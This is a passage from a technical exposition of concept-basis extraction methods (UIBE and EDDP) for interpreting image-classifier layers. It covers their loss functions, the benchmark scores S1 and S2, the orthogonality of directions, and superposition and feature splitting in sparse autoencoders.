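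Entropy depends only on the shares, so a position can have a low sparsity loss even if no detector fires there. The maximum activation loss corrects this by using the outputs themselves inside the logarithm:

L_ma = mean over positions of [−Σ_i q_i log₂ y_i].

The table gives both losses for a single position and three detectors.

| Detector outputs | Sparsity loss | Maximum activation loss |
|---|---|---|
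| (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| (0.09, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.57 | 3.89 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0 |

In the second row, every output is a tenth of the output in the first. The shares are the same, so the entropy is too, but the maximum activation loss rises by log₂ 10, or 3.32. Substituting y_i = q_i Σ_j y_j shows that, at each position, the maximum activation loss equals the entropy minus log₂ Σ_j y_j. For fixed shares, it therefore falls as the total response grows. The maximum activation loss can't replace the sparsity loss because it is zero whenever the responding detectors are fully on, however many there are, as in the third row.

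Both losses would also be zero if one detector fired everywhere and all the others never did. The inactive classifier loss rules this out by requiring each detector to respond at a minimum share ν of all positions:

L_ic = mean over detectors of [(1/ν) · max(0, ν − mean over positions of y_i^γ)].

In the simplest version, ν = τ/I. With τ = 0.7 and 512 detectors, each has to account for about 0.14% of the positions. The exponent γ reduces the contribution of intermediate outputs. At γ = 2.5, an output of 0.9 counts as 0.77 and an output of 0.5 as only 0.18.

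A drawback of this loss is that it penalises the sparsest rotation in the toy layer, because that rotation leaves one of the three detectors without any patches. With I = D, the method has to assign patches to every direction, even if the layer represents fewer than D concepts. This may be one reason why UIBE often returns several detectors with the same label.

The maximum margin loss is simply

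L_mm = 1/M.

The loss favours a gradual sigmoid. A gradual sigmoid gives outputs near 0 or 1 only when the projections lie far from the threshold, so the loss also favours directions that leave a wide gap between patches with and without the concept. Support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, use the same principle.

UIBE minimises 2L_s + 5L_ma + 5L_ic + 0.5L_mm. Doumanoglou and colleagues gave the maximum activation loss (L_ma) more weight than the sparsity loss (L_s) after trying both, and chose the other weights mainly by intuition.

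### Removing the inactive classifier loss

The losses were tested on the last convolutional layer of two networks, a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 and a VGG-16 with batch normalisation trained on ImageNet. Without the inactive classifier loss, S1 was well below that of the natural basis in both networks. S2 was slightly above that of the natural basis in ResNet-18 and no better in VGG-16. Changing the weight of the maximum margin loss from 0.5 to 1.5 made little difference.

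With the inactive classifier loss, S1 was much higher than for the natural basis in both networks. S2 was clearly higher in ResNet-18 but about the same in VGG-16. In VGG-16, UIBE's detectors therefore matched their labels better but did not cover a noticeably better range of concepts.

Including the loss mattered more than its exact settings. Values of τ from 0.3 to 0.9 all gave a higher S1 than the natural basis, and larger values helped more in VGG-16. Giving groups of detectors different minimum shares had only a small effect. One group worked best for ResNet-18 and four for VGG-16.

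Doumanoglou and colleagues then applied the method to an AlexNet trained on Places365 and a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, and again obtained bases that were more interpretable than the natural one. The improvement therefore isn't limited to one architecture. Its size is harder to judge because UIBE and the natural basis have different kinds of threshold.

### A classification loss

UIBE uses the network only as a source of feature vectors, so it can find a direction that separates patches neatly even if the later layers ignore it. *Concept Basis Extraction for Latent Space Interpretation of Image Classifiers* (Doumanoglou, Zarpalas and Driessens, 2024) added a fifth loss that depends on the network's predictions.

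The reasoning is that a photograph of a park may owe its classification to people, trees and benches. If one removes these concepts from the feature vectors, the network should no longer be able to tell what the scene is. The classification loss applies this test to all detectors at once. For each feature vector it computes the distances d_i = w_i·x − b_i to the detectors' boundaries and forms

x′ = x − Σ_i σ(5d_i) d_i w_i.

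The factor σ(5d_i) is close to 1 when the detector fires clearly and close to 0 when it clearly doesn't. Suppose two detectors have distances of 2 and −1. The factors are 0.99995 and 0.007, so the first distance drops almost exactly to 0, which is the concept's boundary, while the second, whose concept was already absent, only changes to about −0.99.

The altered feature map then goes through the rest of the network. The loss is the negative entropy of the predicted class probabilities, which is lowest when all classes are equally likely. Because the network is fixed, training can lower the loss only by finding directions and thresholds whose removal makes the predictions less certain.

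The table compares the bases on three networks. The ResNet-50 was trained on Moments in Time, a dataset of short action videos, and its concepts come from Broden-Action, a version of Broden with added action labels.

| Network | Score | Natural basis | UIBE | UIBE with classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | S1 | 35.52 | 60.93 | 69.43 |
| ResNet-18 | S2 | 18.26 | 28.39 | 31.53 |
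| VGG-16 | S1 | 34.72 | 47.58 | 48.96 |
| VGG-16 | S2 | 11.86 | 11.69 | 12.11 |
| ResNet-50 | S1 | 90.82 | 124.73 | 131.73 |
| ResNet-50 | S2 | 16.24 | 18.47 | 26.94 |

The gain in S2 on ResNet-50 is about 46%, much the largest. In VGG-16 the new loss made very little difference.

Doumanoglou and colleagues chose the loss weights for ResNet-18 and VGG-16 by an automated search that maximised S2 on part of Broden's training images. These settings therefore depend on labels, although the directions are learned from unlabelled feature vectors. For ResNet-50 they reused the ResNet-18 settings without tuning and still got a strong result, which is somewhat reassuring for users who have no labels.

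They also introduced a third score, S3, meant to show whether each detector responds only to its own concept. It compares a table of the IoUs between every detector and every concept with an ideal table, which has a 1 for each detector's own label and zeros elsewhere. S3 is the root mean square difference between the two tables, so lower is better. The reported values for ResNet-18 range only from 0.0256 to 0.0272. With 1,197 concepts, a basis whose detectors had zero IoU with every concept would score 1/√1197, or 0.0289. Most of the score therefore reflects how far the detectors are from a perfect IoU with their own label, which S1 already measures.

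### A shift toward the network's own classes

The classification loss changed which kinds of concepts the detectors found. The table gives the number of detectors with an IoU above 0.04 and, after the slash, the number of different labels among them.

| Network and category | Natural basis | UIBE | UIBE with classification loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, scenes | 261 / 121 | 117 / 110 | 258 / 135 |
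| ResNet-18, objects | 116 / 45 | 248 / 53 | 174 / 46 |
| ResNet-50, actions | 336 / 86 | 140 / 73 | 1,082 / 120 |
| ResNet-50, textures | 357 / 27 | 665 / 39 | 37 / 25 |

The new loss more than doubled the number of scene detectors in the scene classifier and produced many more action detectors in the action recogniser. Doumanoglou and colleagues consider this plausible, given what the networks were trained to do. However, the natural basis of ResNet-18 already had 261 scene detectors, so in that network the loss mostly restored detectors that UIBE had removed.

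The shift may also make explanations less useful. A direction that detects baseball fields does little to explain why a scene classifier chose "baseball field", whereas directions for grass or a batter's box would explain more. Both kinds of label count equally toward S1 and S2. The ResNet-50 result is also highly repetitive, with about nine detectors for each action label.

### EDDP's detectors

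For EDDP, Doumanoglou and colleagues dropped two of UIBE's restrictions. The detectors' directions no longer have to be at right angles, and the method no longer standardises the projections. Each detector has its own threshold and its own weight vector of any length, with the output

y_i = σ(w_i·x − b_i).

The length of w_i now determines how steep the sigmoid is. If the length is 5, a feature vector 0.2 beyond the boundary gives an output of σ(1), or about 0.73. If the length is 4, the vector must be 0.25 beyond the boundary to give the same output. The maximum margin loss therefore becomes the average length of the weight vectors.

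Focal sparsity replaces the plain average in the sparsity loss with a weighted one. It gives more weight to positions where many detectors respond:

L_fs = Σ_p θ_p H_p / Σ_p θ_p.

H_p is the entropy of the shares at position p. The weight θ_p is 1 − m_p^μ, where m_p is approximately the largest share and μ adjusts how the weights vary. If k detectors respond equally, m_p is 1/k. If one detector responds at the first of three positions, two respond equally at the second and four respond equally at the third, the entropies are 0, 1 and 2 bits. With μ = 1, the weights are 0, 0.5 and 0.75, so the focal loss is (0.5 × 1 + 0.75 × 2) / 1.25 = 1.6, compared with a plain average of 1. The focal loss is higher partly because positions where only one detector responds have zero weight and so don't lower it.

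A further loss limits how often a detector may fire. For each detector it computes

max(0, mean over positions of y_i^γ − ρ) / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the largest permitted share of positions. It then combines these values with a smooth version of the maximum, so the most overactive detectors matter most. For ResNet-18 and VGG-16, Doumanoglou and colleagues set the limits at 400 and 50,000 positions per detector, based on the statistics of the concept dataset.

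The upper limit prevents one detector from covering every position, but it also splits common concepts across several detectors. Broden's 63,305 images have about 3.1 million positions in a 7 by 7 grid, so the 50,000-position limit is about 1.6% of the dataset, or somewhat more of the training split. If walls occupy 5% of the positions, no single detector can cover them all, so the method will probably learn several partial wall detectors, each with low recall.

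### Targets in place of weights

EDDP's losses conflict. For example, confident outputs require long weight vectors, while a wide margin requires short ones. In a weighted sum, the balance between the losses depends on coefficients that have no obvious meaning and may need adjusting for every network.

Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore minimise only two of the losses, focal sparsity and a loss that involves the network's predictions, and set an upper limit on each of the others. They enforce these limits with an augmented Lagrangian, a standard technique that keeps raising the penalty on a loss while it exceeds its limit.

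The targets are easier to interpret than weights. The target for the maximum activation loss is 0.8. When only one detector responds at a position, the loss there is −log₂ y, which equals 0.8 when y is 0.57, so on average a lone detector has to be only slightly past its boundary. The inactive classifier loss and the limit on overactive detectors both have a target of zero, so they act as firm requirements.

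Targets are easier to understand than weights, but they still need tuning, at least on EfficientNet. With 1,120 directions on that network, lowering the target for the average length of the weight vectors from 5 to 4 raised S2 from 16.5 to 23.0. On ResNet-18, the same change raised it only from 32.1 to 32.3.

### Uncertainty region alignment

EDDP's second loss builds on the idea behind the 2024 classification loss, which moves a feature vector only to the boundaries of the detectors that fire. But the absence of a concept can also be evidence for a class. For example, a network may be more confident in "desert" because it detects no trees.

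In uncertainty region alignment, Doumanoglou and colleagues move the feature vector to where every detector is undecided, whether it fired before or not. The new vector x′ has to satisfy

w_i·x′ − b_i = 0 for every i.

They then require the network's prediction to be uncertain as well, again by maximising the entropy of the class probabilities. For the two detectors with distances of 2 and −1, the earlier loss produced distances of about 0 and −1, while this one is meant to produce 0 and 0.

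When the directions aren't at right angles, one can't treat the detectors separately. With the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), both with a threshold of 1, the vector (3, 4) is at a distance of 2 from the first boundary and 4 from the second. Subtracting 2 times the first direction and 4 times the second gives (−1.4, 0.8), which is well past the first boundary. The correct point is (1, 0.5), where both projections equal 1.

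The two variants of EDDP differ in the path to this region.

- EDDP-U takes the shortest route. If W is the matrix with the detectors' weight vectors as columns and b the vector of their thresholds, the vector moves by (Wᵀ)⁺(Wᵀx − b), where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a generalisation of the matrix inverse.
- EDDP-C allows movement only along combinations of the encoding directions, which describe how a feature vector changes when more of a concept is present. With these as the columns of S, the vector moves by S(WᵀS)⁺(Wᵀx − b).

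In both cases, the network's activation function then removes values that the next layer could not normally receive.

When I = D and the directions are independent, the equations have only one solution, so every position in every image would move to the same point. The loss would then test the network on a single constant feature map. Doumanoglou and colleagues had better results when they moved each vector only a random 10% to 50% of the way.

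A partial move leaves 50 to 90% of the distance to every boundary, so each detector's decision before the activation function is unchanged. Training therefore penalises confident predictions at points where the detectors' outputs are not yet uncertain. The loss favours directions along which the network's confidence drops quickly. This is useful, but it is a weaker condition than making the network's and the detectors' regions of uncertainty coincide.

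The full procedure is also much longer than UIBE's. It first learns orthogonal detectors, then removes the restrictions and adds the new losses. For EDDP-C, a third stage estimates the encoding directions and adjusts everything together. For ResNet-18, the three stages take 500, 2,500 and 1,250 passes through the data, compared with 300 for UIBE.

### What each of EDDP's losses adds

Doumanoglou and colleagues added the new losses one at a time to detectors without the right-angle restriction. The table gives the S2 scores for 448 directions in ResNet-18 and 1,120 in EfficientNet.

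| Losses | ResNet-18 | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sparsity | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| Focal sparsity | 25.4 | 14.1 |
| Focal sparsity and limit on overactive detectors | 29.0 | 16.0 |
| The same with uncertainty region alignment (EDDP-U) | 32.1 | 16.5 |

In ResNet-18, each addition increased the variety of concepts, with focal sparsity contributing the most, but precision fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Uncertainty region alignment helped modestly in ResNet-18 and hardly at all in EfficientNet. In a ResNet-50 with 1,792 directions, it raised S2 from 30.8 to 34.2.

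Synthetic data make it possible to test the method without human labels. Doumanoglou and colleagues generated eight-channel feature vectors in which each position showed exactly one of three concepts, and added two sources of irrelevant variation. The three learned detectors each matched a different concept with an IoU of 1. This shows that the method can recover the right detectors when its assumptions hold exactly. In a real network, it is unlikely that every position has a single concept or that the number of detectors is set correctly from the start, as they were here.

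### EDDP against PCA, NMF and the channels

The experiments on real networks compare the method with PCA, NMF and the natural basis, all computed on images of every kind. The table gives the results for the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18 with 512 directions.

| Measure | Natural basis | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Redundancy | 1.79 | 10.05 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
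| Precision | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | 0.43 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| S1 | 34.61 | 19.41 | 52.51 | 50.29 |
| S2 | 18.74 | 5.62 | 37.78 | 36.99 |

NMF is missing because it returns the channels themselves when given as many directions as channels. With 448 directions, it had a precision of 0.67 and an S2 of 18.2, compared with 0.83 and 32.1 for EDDP-U.

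EDDP's detectors fire at more positions than those of the other bases, with fewer firing at each position, and they are right more often. This low redundancy is partly a direct result of the training objective, so it isn't independent evidence of quality. Precision and S2 are more informative because they depend on labels that training doesn't use.

Thresholds account for part of the difference in precision. The natural basis and NMF use the top 0.5% of positions. Doumanoglou and colleagues report using the top 20% for PCA, but 512 detectors would then have a redundancy of about 102 instead of 10. In all five networks they studied, PCA's redundancy matches a threshold of about the top 2%. With either threshold, PCA's detectors fire at more positions than the others, which tends to lower their precision.

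Average precision avoids this problem because it needs no threshold. PCA still scores only 0.16, so its directions do match Broden's concepts less well. EDDP still outperforms the natural basis, but by a smaller margin, particularly for EDDP-C, which scores 0.47 against the natural basis's 0.43.

The natural basis has 414 detectors with an IoU above 0.04 and both EDDP variants have 407, so EDDP doesn't increase the number of interpretable directions in this network. It does increase the number of different labels by about 30%, from 204 to 264 for EDDP-U and 269 for EDDP-C. S2 roughly doubles, so much of its improvement must come from higher IoUs. The learned thresholds probably contribute to these higher IoUs.

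NMF and PCA may also be at a disadvantage in this setting. ICE and CRAFT apply NMF to one class at a time, and Doumanoglou and colleagues acknowledge that both methods could be less effective on all classes at once. To keep the computation manageable, they averaged the feature maps down to a 2 by 2 grid before running NMF, which blends neighbouring patches. The results show that EDDP finds a better single set of directions for a whole layer, but they don't show that it explains a single class better than CRAFT does.

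### Results across five networks

The next table gives precision and, after the slash, S2 for all five networks with I = D. EfficientNet, Inception-v3 and VGG-16 were trained on ImageNet.

| Network | Natural basis | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.69 / 18.7 | 0.25 / 5.6 | 0.82 / 37.8 | 0.81 / 37.0 |
| EfficientNet | 0.56 / 7.1 | 0.28 / 3.1 | 0.74 / 19.1 | 0.73 / 19.0 |
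| Inception-v3 | 0.58 / 14.3 | 0.26 / 4.2 | 0.85 / 32.1 | 0.75 / 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.47 / 16.6 | 0.15 / 3.6 | 0.72 / 33.0 | 0.72 / 36.0 |
| VGG-16 | 0.58 / 10.3 | 0.29 / 3.5 | 0.61 / 11.1 | 0.62 / 10.8 |

In four of the networks, EDDP's directions have about twice the S2 of the natural basis or more. But in most of the networks they also affect the outputs least, a trade-off that matters for their use in explanations.

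On EfficientNet, PCA has a higher S1 (48.0) than EDDP-U (40.4) and EDDP-C (37.0), but most of that score comes from detectors that share a few labels. EDDP's detectors are also weak on this network, with a mean IoU of about 0.03, below Network Dissection's cut-off. NMF was not applicable because EfficientNet's activation function allows negative values.

VGG-16 is the exception in precision, where NMF reaches 0.62 with 448 directions, compared with 0.61 for EDDP-C and 0.59 for EDDP-U. With 384 directions, NMF also has a slightly higher S2 than EDDP-U (9.7 against 9.4). EDDP is still ahead on S1 and on the CLIP distances.

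The small gain in S2 fits the earlier results on a VGG-16, where UIBE didn't improve S2 and adding the classification loss raised it by less than half a point. None of the three versions of the method, which use different losses and different ways of setting them, has found a much wider range of Broden's concepts in this architecture than its channels already detect. Training on ImageNet can't fully explain this, because EfficientNet and Inception-v3 were trained on it too. VGG-16's last layer may represent fewer of these concepts in separable form, or its channels may already be close to the best directions available.

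## Basis size and feature dimension

With an unsupervised method, the researcher chooses the basis size I before the search begins, usually without knowing how many concepts the layer represents. For EDDP, Doumanoglou and colleagues tried setting I to three quarters, seven eighths and all of the feature dimension D. Sparse autoencoders often use far more than D directions. The basis size affects how much of a feature vector the directions can describe, whether they can all be at right angles to each other, and whether a vector has only one set of codes.

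### Fewer directions than channels

If I is smaller than D, the directions span only part of the feature space. When they are at right angles and have length 1, each feature vector splits into a described part and a residual r:

x = Σ (w_i·x) w_i + r, with ‖x‖² = Σ (w_i·x)² + ‖r‖².

If a feature vector is (3, 4, 12) and the two concept directions lie along the first two channels, the residual is (0, 0, 12), which holds 144/169, or 85%, of the vector's squared length. Both concept detectors may work perfectly, but neither responds to a change in the third channel, which the network's later layers still receive and may use.

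The residual also affects EDDP's uncertainty region alignment, which moves feature vectors toward points where every detector is undecided. With 448 independent directions in ResNet-18's 512 channels, these points form a 64-dimensional flat region. The shortest move there leaves the residual unchanged, so a full move would erase only the information the detectors use. The loss is lower when predictions after the move are uncertain, which discourages solutions where the residual alone still identifies the class.

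### As many directions as channels

If I equals D and the directions are at right angles, the new basis is a rotation of the natural basis, possibly with a reflection. There is no residual, so all such bases keep the same amount of information, though people may understand the directions of some better than others.

When the basis has as many directions as there are channels, NMF can reconstruct the activations perfectly by using the channels themselves as its directions, so the EDDP comparisons have no separate NMF results at this size. PCA still gives a definite basis because it ranks its directions.

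### How far apart directions can point

Concepts that exclude each other might have directions more than 90 degrees apart, but many directions can't all be much further apart than that. For I directions of length 1,

0 ≤ ‖w_1 + … + w_I‖² = I + Σ_(i≠j) w_i·w_j.

The last sum has I(I − 1) terms, each the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Their average is therefore at least −1/(I − 1), so at least one pair has a cosine at least this large. When I is at most D + 1, a regular simplex reaches this limit, such as an equilateral triangle in two dimensions or a regular tetrahedron in three.

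| Number of directions | Largest possible minimum angle |
|---|---|
| 3 | 120° |
| 11 | 95.7° |
| 64 | 90.9° |
| 512 | 90.1° |

For UIBE, Doumanoglou and colleagues studied the same question numerically, using gradient descent to push I vectors as far apart as possible in D dimensions, for various I and D with I ≤ D. With more than 64 vectors, the vectors ended up nearly orthogonal. The formula is consistent with this and shows that adding channels doesn't let the vectors spread further apart once D is at least I − 1.

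For D + 2 to 2D directions in D dimensions, the largest possible minimum angle between any two of them is exactly 90 degrees. The D channel directions, together with the negatives of some of them, achieve this angle. For 660 directions in 512 dimensions, this construction gives 148 pairs of opposite directions.

If every direction should have its own line, the relevant limit is the Welch bound, which concerns the size of the cosines regardless of sign. The matrix of all products w_i·w_j has a diagonal that sums to I and at most D non-zero eigenvalues, so its squared entries sum to at least I²/D. Subtracting the diagonal and averaging over the remaining entries gives

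average of (w_i·w_j)² ≥ (I − D) / (D(I − 1)).

For I = 660 and D = 512, the right-hand side is 0.00044 and its square root is 0.021, so at least one pair of lines must be 1.2 degrees or more from perpendicular. In 512 channels, 660 directions can't be exactly orthogonal, but in principle they could come very close.

### The argument for right angles

UIBE requires its directions to be at right angles to each other, and Doumanoglou and colleagues justify this by considering pairs of concepts. Some concepts are independent, such as "car" and "red". If their directions were 60 degrees apart, moving a feature vector 2 units along "car" would raise its projection onto "red" by 1. A patch with a strong car signal might then count as red whatever its colour. At an angle above 90 degrees, the same move would make the patch seem less red. Moving along one direction leaves the projection onto the other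 unchanged only if the two are at right angles. The argument assumes that a stronger car signal moves the feature vector along the direction that detects cars, which need not be true.

Other concepts exclude each other, such as "car" and "tree". An angle above 90 degrees between their vectors would make sense, since evidence for one is evidence against the other. But the vectors of a large group of such concepts can't all be much more than 90 degrees apart, so Doumanoglou and colleagues accept right angles as an approximation.

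Right angles are a good approximation for a large group of mutually exclusive concepts such as Broden's 584 objects, where the largest angle that all pairs can share is 90.1 degrees. This angle is larger for small groups. The 11 colours could all be 95.7 degrees apart, and two exclusive concepts could point in opposite directions. Several small groups could keep these larger angles if each had its own few dimensions, at right angles to those of the other groups. Right angles are therefore a poorer approximation for "red" and "white" than for two of several hundred objects.

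The argument fails for concepts that tend to occur together, and Doumanoglou and colleagues say UIBE does not handle this case. For example, a patch of a car wheel is also a patch of a car. Suppose the direction for car doors is (1, 0) and the one for car wheels is (0, 1). A natural direction for the whole car is (1, 1)/√2, at 45 degrees to both. An orthogonal basis of this plane can contain the directions for doors and wheels, or those for the whole car and a contrast between doors and wheels, but not those for doors, wheels and the whole car together. Many of Broden's labels are object parts, so the problem could affect a substantial share of the concepts used to score a basis.

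### Angles between supervised directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues also measured the angles between directions learned from labels when the directions were not required to be orthogonal. They trained IBD's classifiers for 660 objects and parts on the last layers of ResNet-18 and VGG-16, which each have 512 channels. The last row of the table gives approximate values calculated for 660 random directions in the same space.

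| Directions | Mean angle | Standard deviation | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD, ResNet-18 | 85.7° | 3.8° | 45.5° | 99.5° |
| IBD, VGG-16 | 88.2° | 2.8° | 57.7° | 100.0° |
| Random | 90° | 2.5° | 78° | 102° |

They call the IBD directions approximately orthogonal and suggest that this supports their view that interpretable bases should be orthogonal. But random directions are closer to orthogonal than either set. Two random directions in a 512-dimensional space are usually nearly perpendicular, so the averages are weak evidence that concept directions tend to be orthogonal.

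In ResNet-18, the mean angle corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.08, so the directions share a small component. The closest pairs are much too close to be accidental. An angle of 45.5 degrees means a cosine of 0.70, whereas the closest of the 217,470 random pairs would have a cosine of about 0.2. Doumanoglou and colleagues don't say which concepts form these pairs. Obvious candidates are parts and their objects, or nearly synonymous labels, and an orthogonal basis would have to put their directions at right angles.

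### Dropping the right-angle restriction

EDDP allows any angle between its detectors' directions. To test the effect, Doumanoglou and colleagues compared three versions of the method in ResNet-18, each with 448 directions and without uncertainty region alignment. The third version adds focal sparsity and the limit on overactive detectors.

| Version | Precision | Recall | Redundancy | S1 | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
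| Orthogonal | 0.71 | 0.30 | 2.25 | 54.3 | 26.4 |
| Any angle, same losses | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 40.9 | 19.1 |
| Any angle, added losses | 0.83 | 0.22 | 1.29 | 47.1 | 29.0 |

Dropping only the orthogonality restriction made the detectors more precise but lowered S2 by more than a quarter. A likely reason is that, without it, several directions can be nearly parallel and split a single concept among them.

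With the added losses, the non-orthogonal detectors surpassed the orthogonal ones on S2 but still had lower S1 and recall. Their CLIP distance, for which lower is better, was also slightly worse (6.64 against 6.44). The published comparison doesn't include orthogonal detectors with the added losses, which might have improved them too, so it doesn't establish that removing the orthogonality constraint caused the gain in variety.

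The next table compares S2 on three networks for the orthogonal detectors and the unrestricted detectors with added losses, first without and then with uncertainty region alignment.

| Network and basis size | Orthogonal | Any angle | Orthogonal, aligned | Any angle, aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 448 | 26.4 | 29.0 | 26.1 | 32.1 |
| EfficientNet, 1,120 | 14.4 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 16.5 |
| ResNet-50, 1,792 | 29.4 | 30.8 | 33.0 | 34.2 |

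With alignment, the unrestricted detectors are clearly better only in ResNet-18. In EfficientNet, S2 is almost the same for both versions, but S1 is much higher for the orthogonal detectors (52.9 against 31.4). In ResNet-50, S1 is higher for the unrestricted detectors (162.9 against 137.8). Requiring orthogonal directions may be wrong in principle for concepts such as cars and wheels, but in these networks it reduces the variety of concepts found only slightly.

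### Results as the basis grows

The number of different concepts that EDDP finds in ResNet-18 rises steadily with the basis size. The table shows how many labels have at least one detector with an IoU above 0.04.

| Basis size | PCA | NMF | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 64 | 175 | 197 | 194 |
| 448 | 65 | 194 | 222 | 223 |
| 512 | 63 | 204 (natural basis) | 264 | 269 |

At every basis size, the number of different labels for EDDP-C is close to half the number of directions, and about 80% of the detectors pass the IoU cut-off. The number of labels grows slightly faster than the basis and shows no sign of levelling off at D. Of the 75 labels gained between 384 and 512 directions, 51 are scenes, which the network was trained to predict, and 15 are objects.

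PCA does not benefit from a larger basis because the existing directions stay the same and the added ones explain the least variation. The small drop from 65 to 63 probably comes from details of the computation, since adding directions can't remove a label from the earlier ones.

EDDP's detectors also become narrower as the basis grows. Coverage stays at 86% and redundancy at about 1.3, so more detectors share the same number of activations. From the smallest basis to the largest, the average EDDP-C detector's firing rate falls from 0.34% to 0.25% of positions, and mean recall falls from 0.23 to 0.20.

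The pattern varies across networks, as the S2 scores for EDDP-C show.

| Network | D | I = ¾ D | I = ⅞ D | I = D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 27.5 | 31.3 | 37.0 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 8.9 | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 14.5 | 16.4 | 19.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 31.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 34.8 | 36.7 | 36.0 |

Adding 512 directions makes very little difference in ResNet-50. The smallest basis already has 1,536 directions, which may cover most of the labelled concepts that the method can separate in that layer. ResNet-18 has far fewer channels, so a limit of 512 directions is more likely to leave concepts out.

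Inception-v3 is the exception. As the basis grows, the number of different labels found by EDDP-U falls from 208 to 180, then rises to 256. The middle size gave more detectors above the cut-off than the largest (1,146 against 987), but 992 of them shared only 65 object labels, about 15 detectors per label. The extra directions therefore mainly produced detectors with repeated labels. The published spreads are across detectors, not training runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the dip is due to basis size and how much to chance.

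### More directions than channels

When I exceeds D, a feature vector no longer has a unique set of codes. Suppose a layer with two channels, before its ReLU, has directions for sky, grass and sand at 120 degrees to one another:

w_1 = (1, 0), w_2 = (−½, √3/2), w_3 = (−½, −√3/2).

These directions sum to zero, so adding the same number to all three coefficients of a code leaves the vector unchanged. For example, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both give the vector (1, 0) with zero reconstruction error, although the first means that the patch shows only sky and the second that it shows all three concepts.

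A sparsity rule resolves this by preferring the codes with the fewest non-zero entries or the smallest sum, which here are (1, 0, 0). In general, the rule works better when the directions are further apart. Let μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. A standard theorem in sparse coding states that a code with k non-zero entries is the only one that sparse, and that no sparser one exists, if

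k < (1 + 1/μ) / 2.

If 660 directions in 512 dimensions reached the Welch bound, μ would be 0.021 and the theorem would cover up to 24 concepts at a position. With the 0.70 measured for IBD's closest pair in ResNet-18, it covers only one. The guarantee is worst-case, so a single close pair can ruin it even if all the other directions are well separated. Still, if a set includes both cars and wheels, the theorem can't guarantee that sparsity finds the right codes.

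Neither UIBE nor EDDP has been tested with more directions than channels. In the UIBE paper, Doumanoglou and colleagues suggest relaxing the orthogonality of the directions slightly to allow such a basis. In the EDDP paper, they say that their method has no technical restriction to I ≤ D. The losses work at any size, but uncertainty region alignment would change. With 660 detectors and 512 channels, a point on every detector's decision boundary would have to satisfy 660 equations in 512 unknowns, and normally no such point exists. The pseudoinverse in EDDP-U would instead give the point with the least squared error, which may still be off many of the boundaries.

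### Superposition

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives a general reason to expect a layer to represent more concepts than it has channels. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress many input features into fewer dimensions and then restore them. When the features were rarely active together, the networks could represent more features than dimensions by using directions that were not at right angles. Elhage and colleagues call this sharing of dimensions superposition. In one case, five features in two dimensions pointed to the corners of a regular pentagon. When many features were active at once, the networks tended to keep the most important ones and drop the rest.

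If only sky is present, with strength 1, the projections onto the sky, grass and sand directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so a threshold of 0.25 detects only sky. If sky and grass are both present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the same threshold correctly detects both and excludes sand. If all three are present, their directions cancel and no concept is detected. Two channels can therefore be enough to detect three concepts, as long as all three never occur together.

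High-dimensional layers have room for many more nearly orthogonal directions. In 512 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.044, no matter how many other directions there are. If k unrelated concepts are present with strength 1, together they typically shift the projection for an absent concept by about 0.044 × √k, which is 0.1 for 5 concepts and 0.44 for 100. A threshold can easily remove an error of 0.1, but an error of 0.44 could be mistaken for a real signal. Superposition is therefore practical when only a few of the possible concepts are present at each position, which UIBE also assumes from the start.

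It is less clear how much superposition occurs in image classifiers. IBD's classifiers detect 660 concepts reasonably well in ResNet-18's 512 channels. Superposition would explain this, but there are other explanations. If the direction for "car" is the sum of the directions for its parts, a linear classifier can detect "car" without the network needing another dimension for it. Synonyms and broader categories can have the same effect. Counting the labels that a linear classifier can detect therefore doesn't give the number of features that the network represents separately.

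### Splitting and absorption

If layers do represent more concepts than they have channels, a sparse autoencoder with I greater than D is a natural way to look for them. But adding directions can also change the concepts that a smaller autoencoder would have found. Researchers studying language models describe two such changes, feature splitting and feature absorption.

In feature splitting, several narrower directions replace a broad one. Suppose poodle patches have the feature vector (4, 2) and terrier patches (2, 4). A single dog direction along (1, 1) reconstructs both as (3, 3), with a squared error of 2 per patch. Two directions, one for each breed, reconstruct the patches exactly and still need only one nonzero code per patch. A larger autoencoder can therefore lower its error by splitting dogs into breeds, and then perhaps each breed into front and side views. The narrower directions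 may be meaningful, but there is no obvious basis size at which to stop.

In absorption, the direction for a broad concept remains but is inactive on some instances of that concept. This can occur because the sparsity penalty favours a single direction for a frequent combination, such as leaves against the sky. If one direction represents "car and wheel" together, a wheel patch can be encoded without the car direction. The car code is then zero on that patch, and the apparent car detector responds to every part of the car except the wheels.

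UIBE can't handle correlated concepts such as car and wheel because its directions must be at right angles to each other. A sparse autoencoder can place directions 45 degrees apart, but its sparsity constraint discourages the car and wheel directions from being active together. A user who looks only at the strongest examples of the car direction might never notice if wheels are missing, since those examples can all be doors and bonnets.

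### Dictionary size in vision autoencoders

Rocchi and colleagues provide some evidence on how the size of a sparse autoencoder matters for images. They varied the expansion factor, I/D, of TopK autoencoders, using the convolutional network ResNet-50, the vision transformers ViT and DINOv2, and images from ImageNet and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. As a reference, they took directions from concept bottleneck models, which are trained to predict named concepts and then use those predictions to choose a class.

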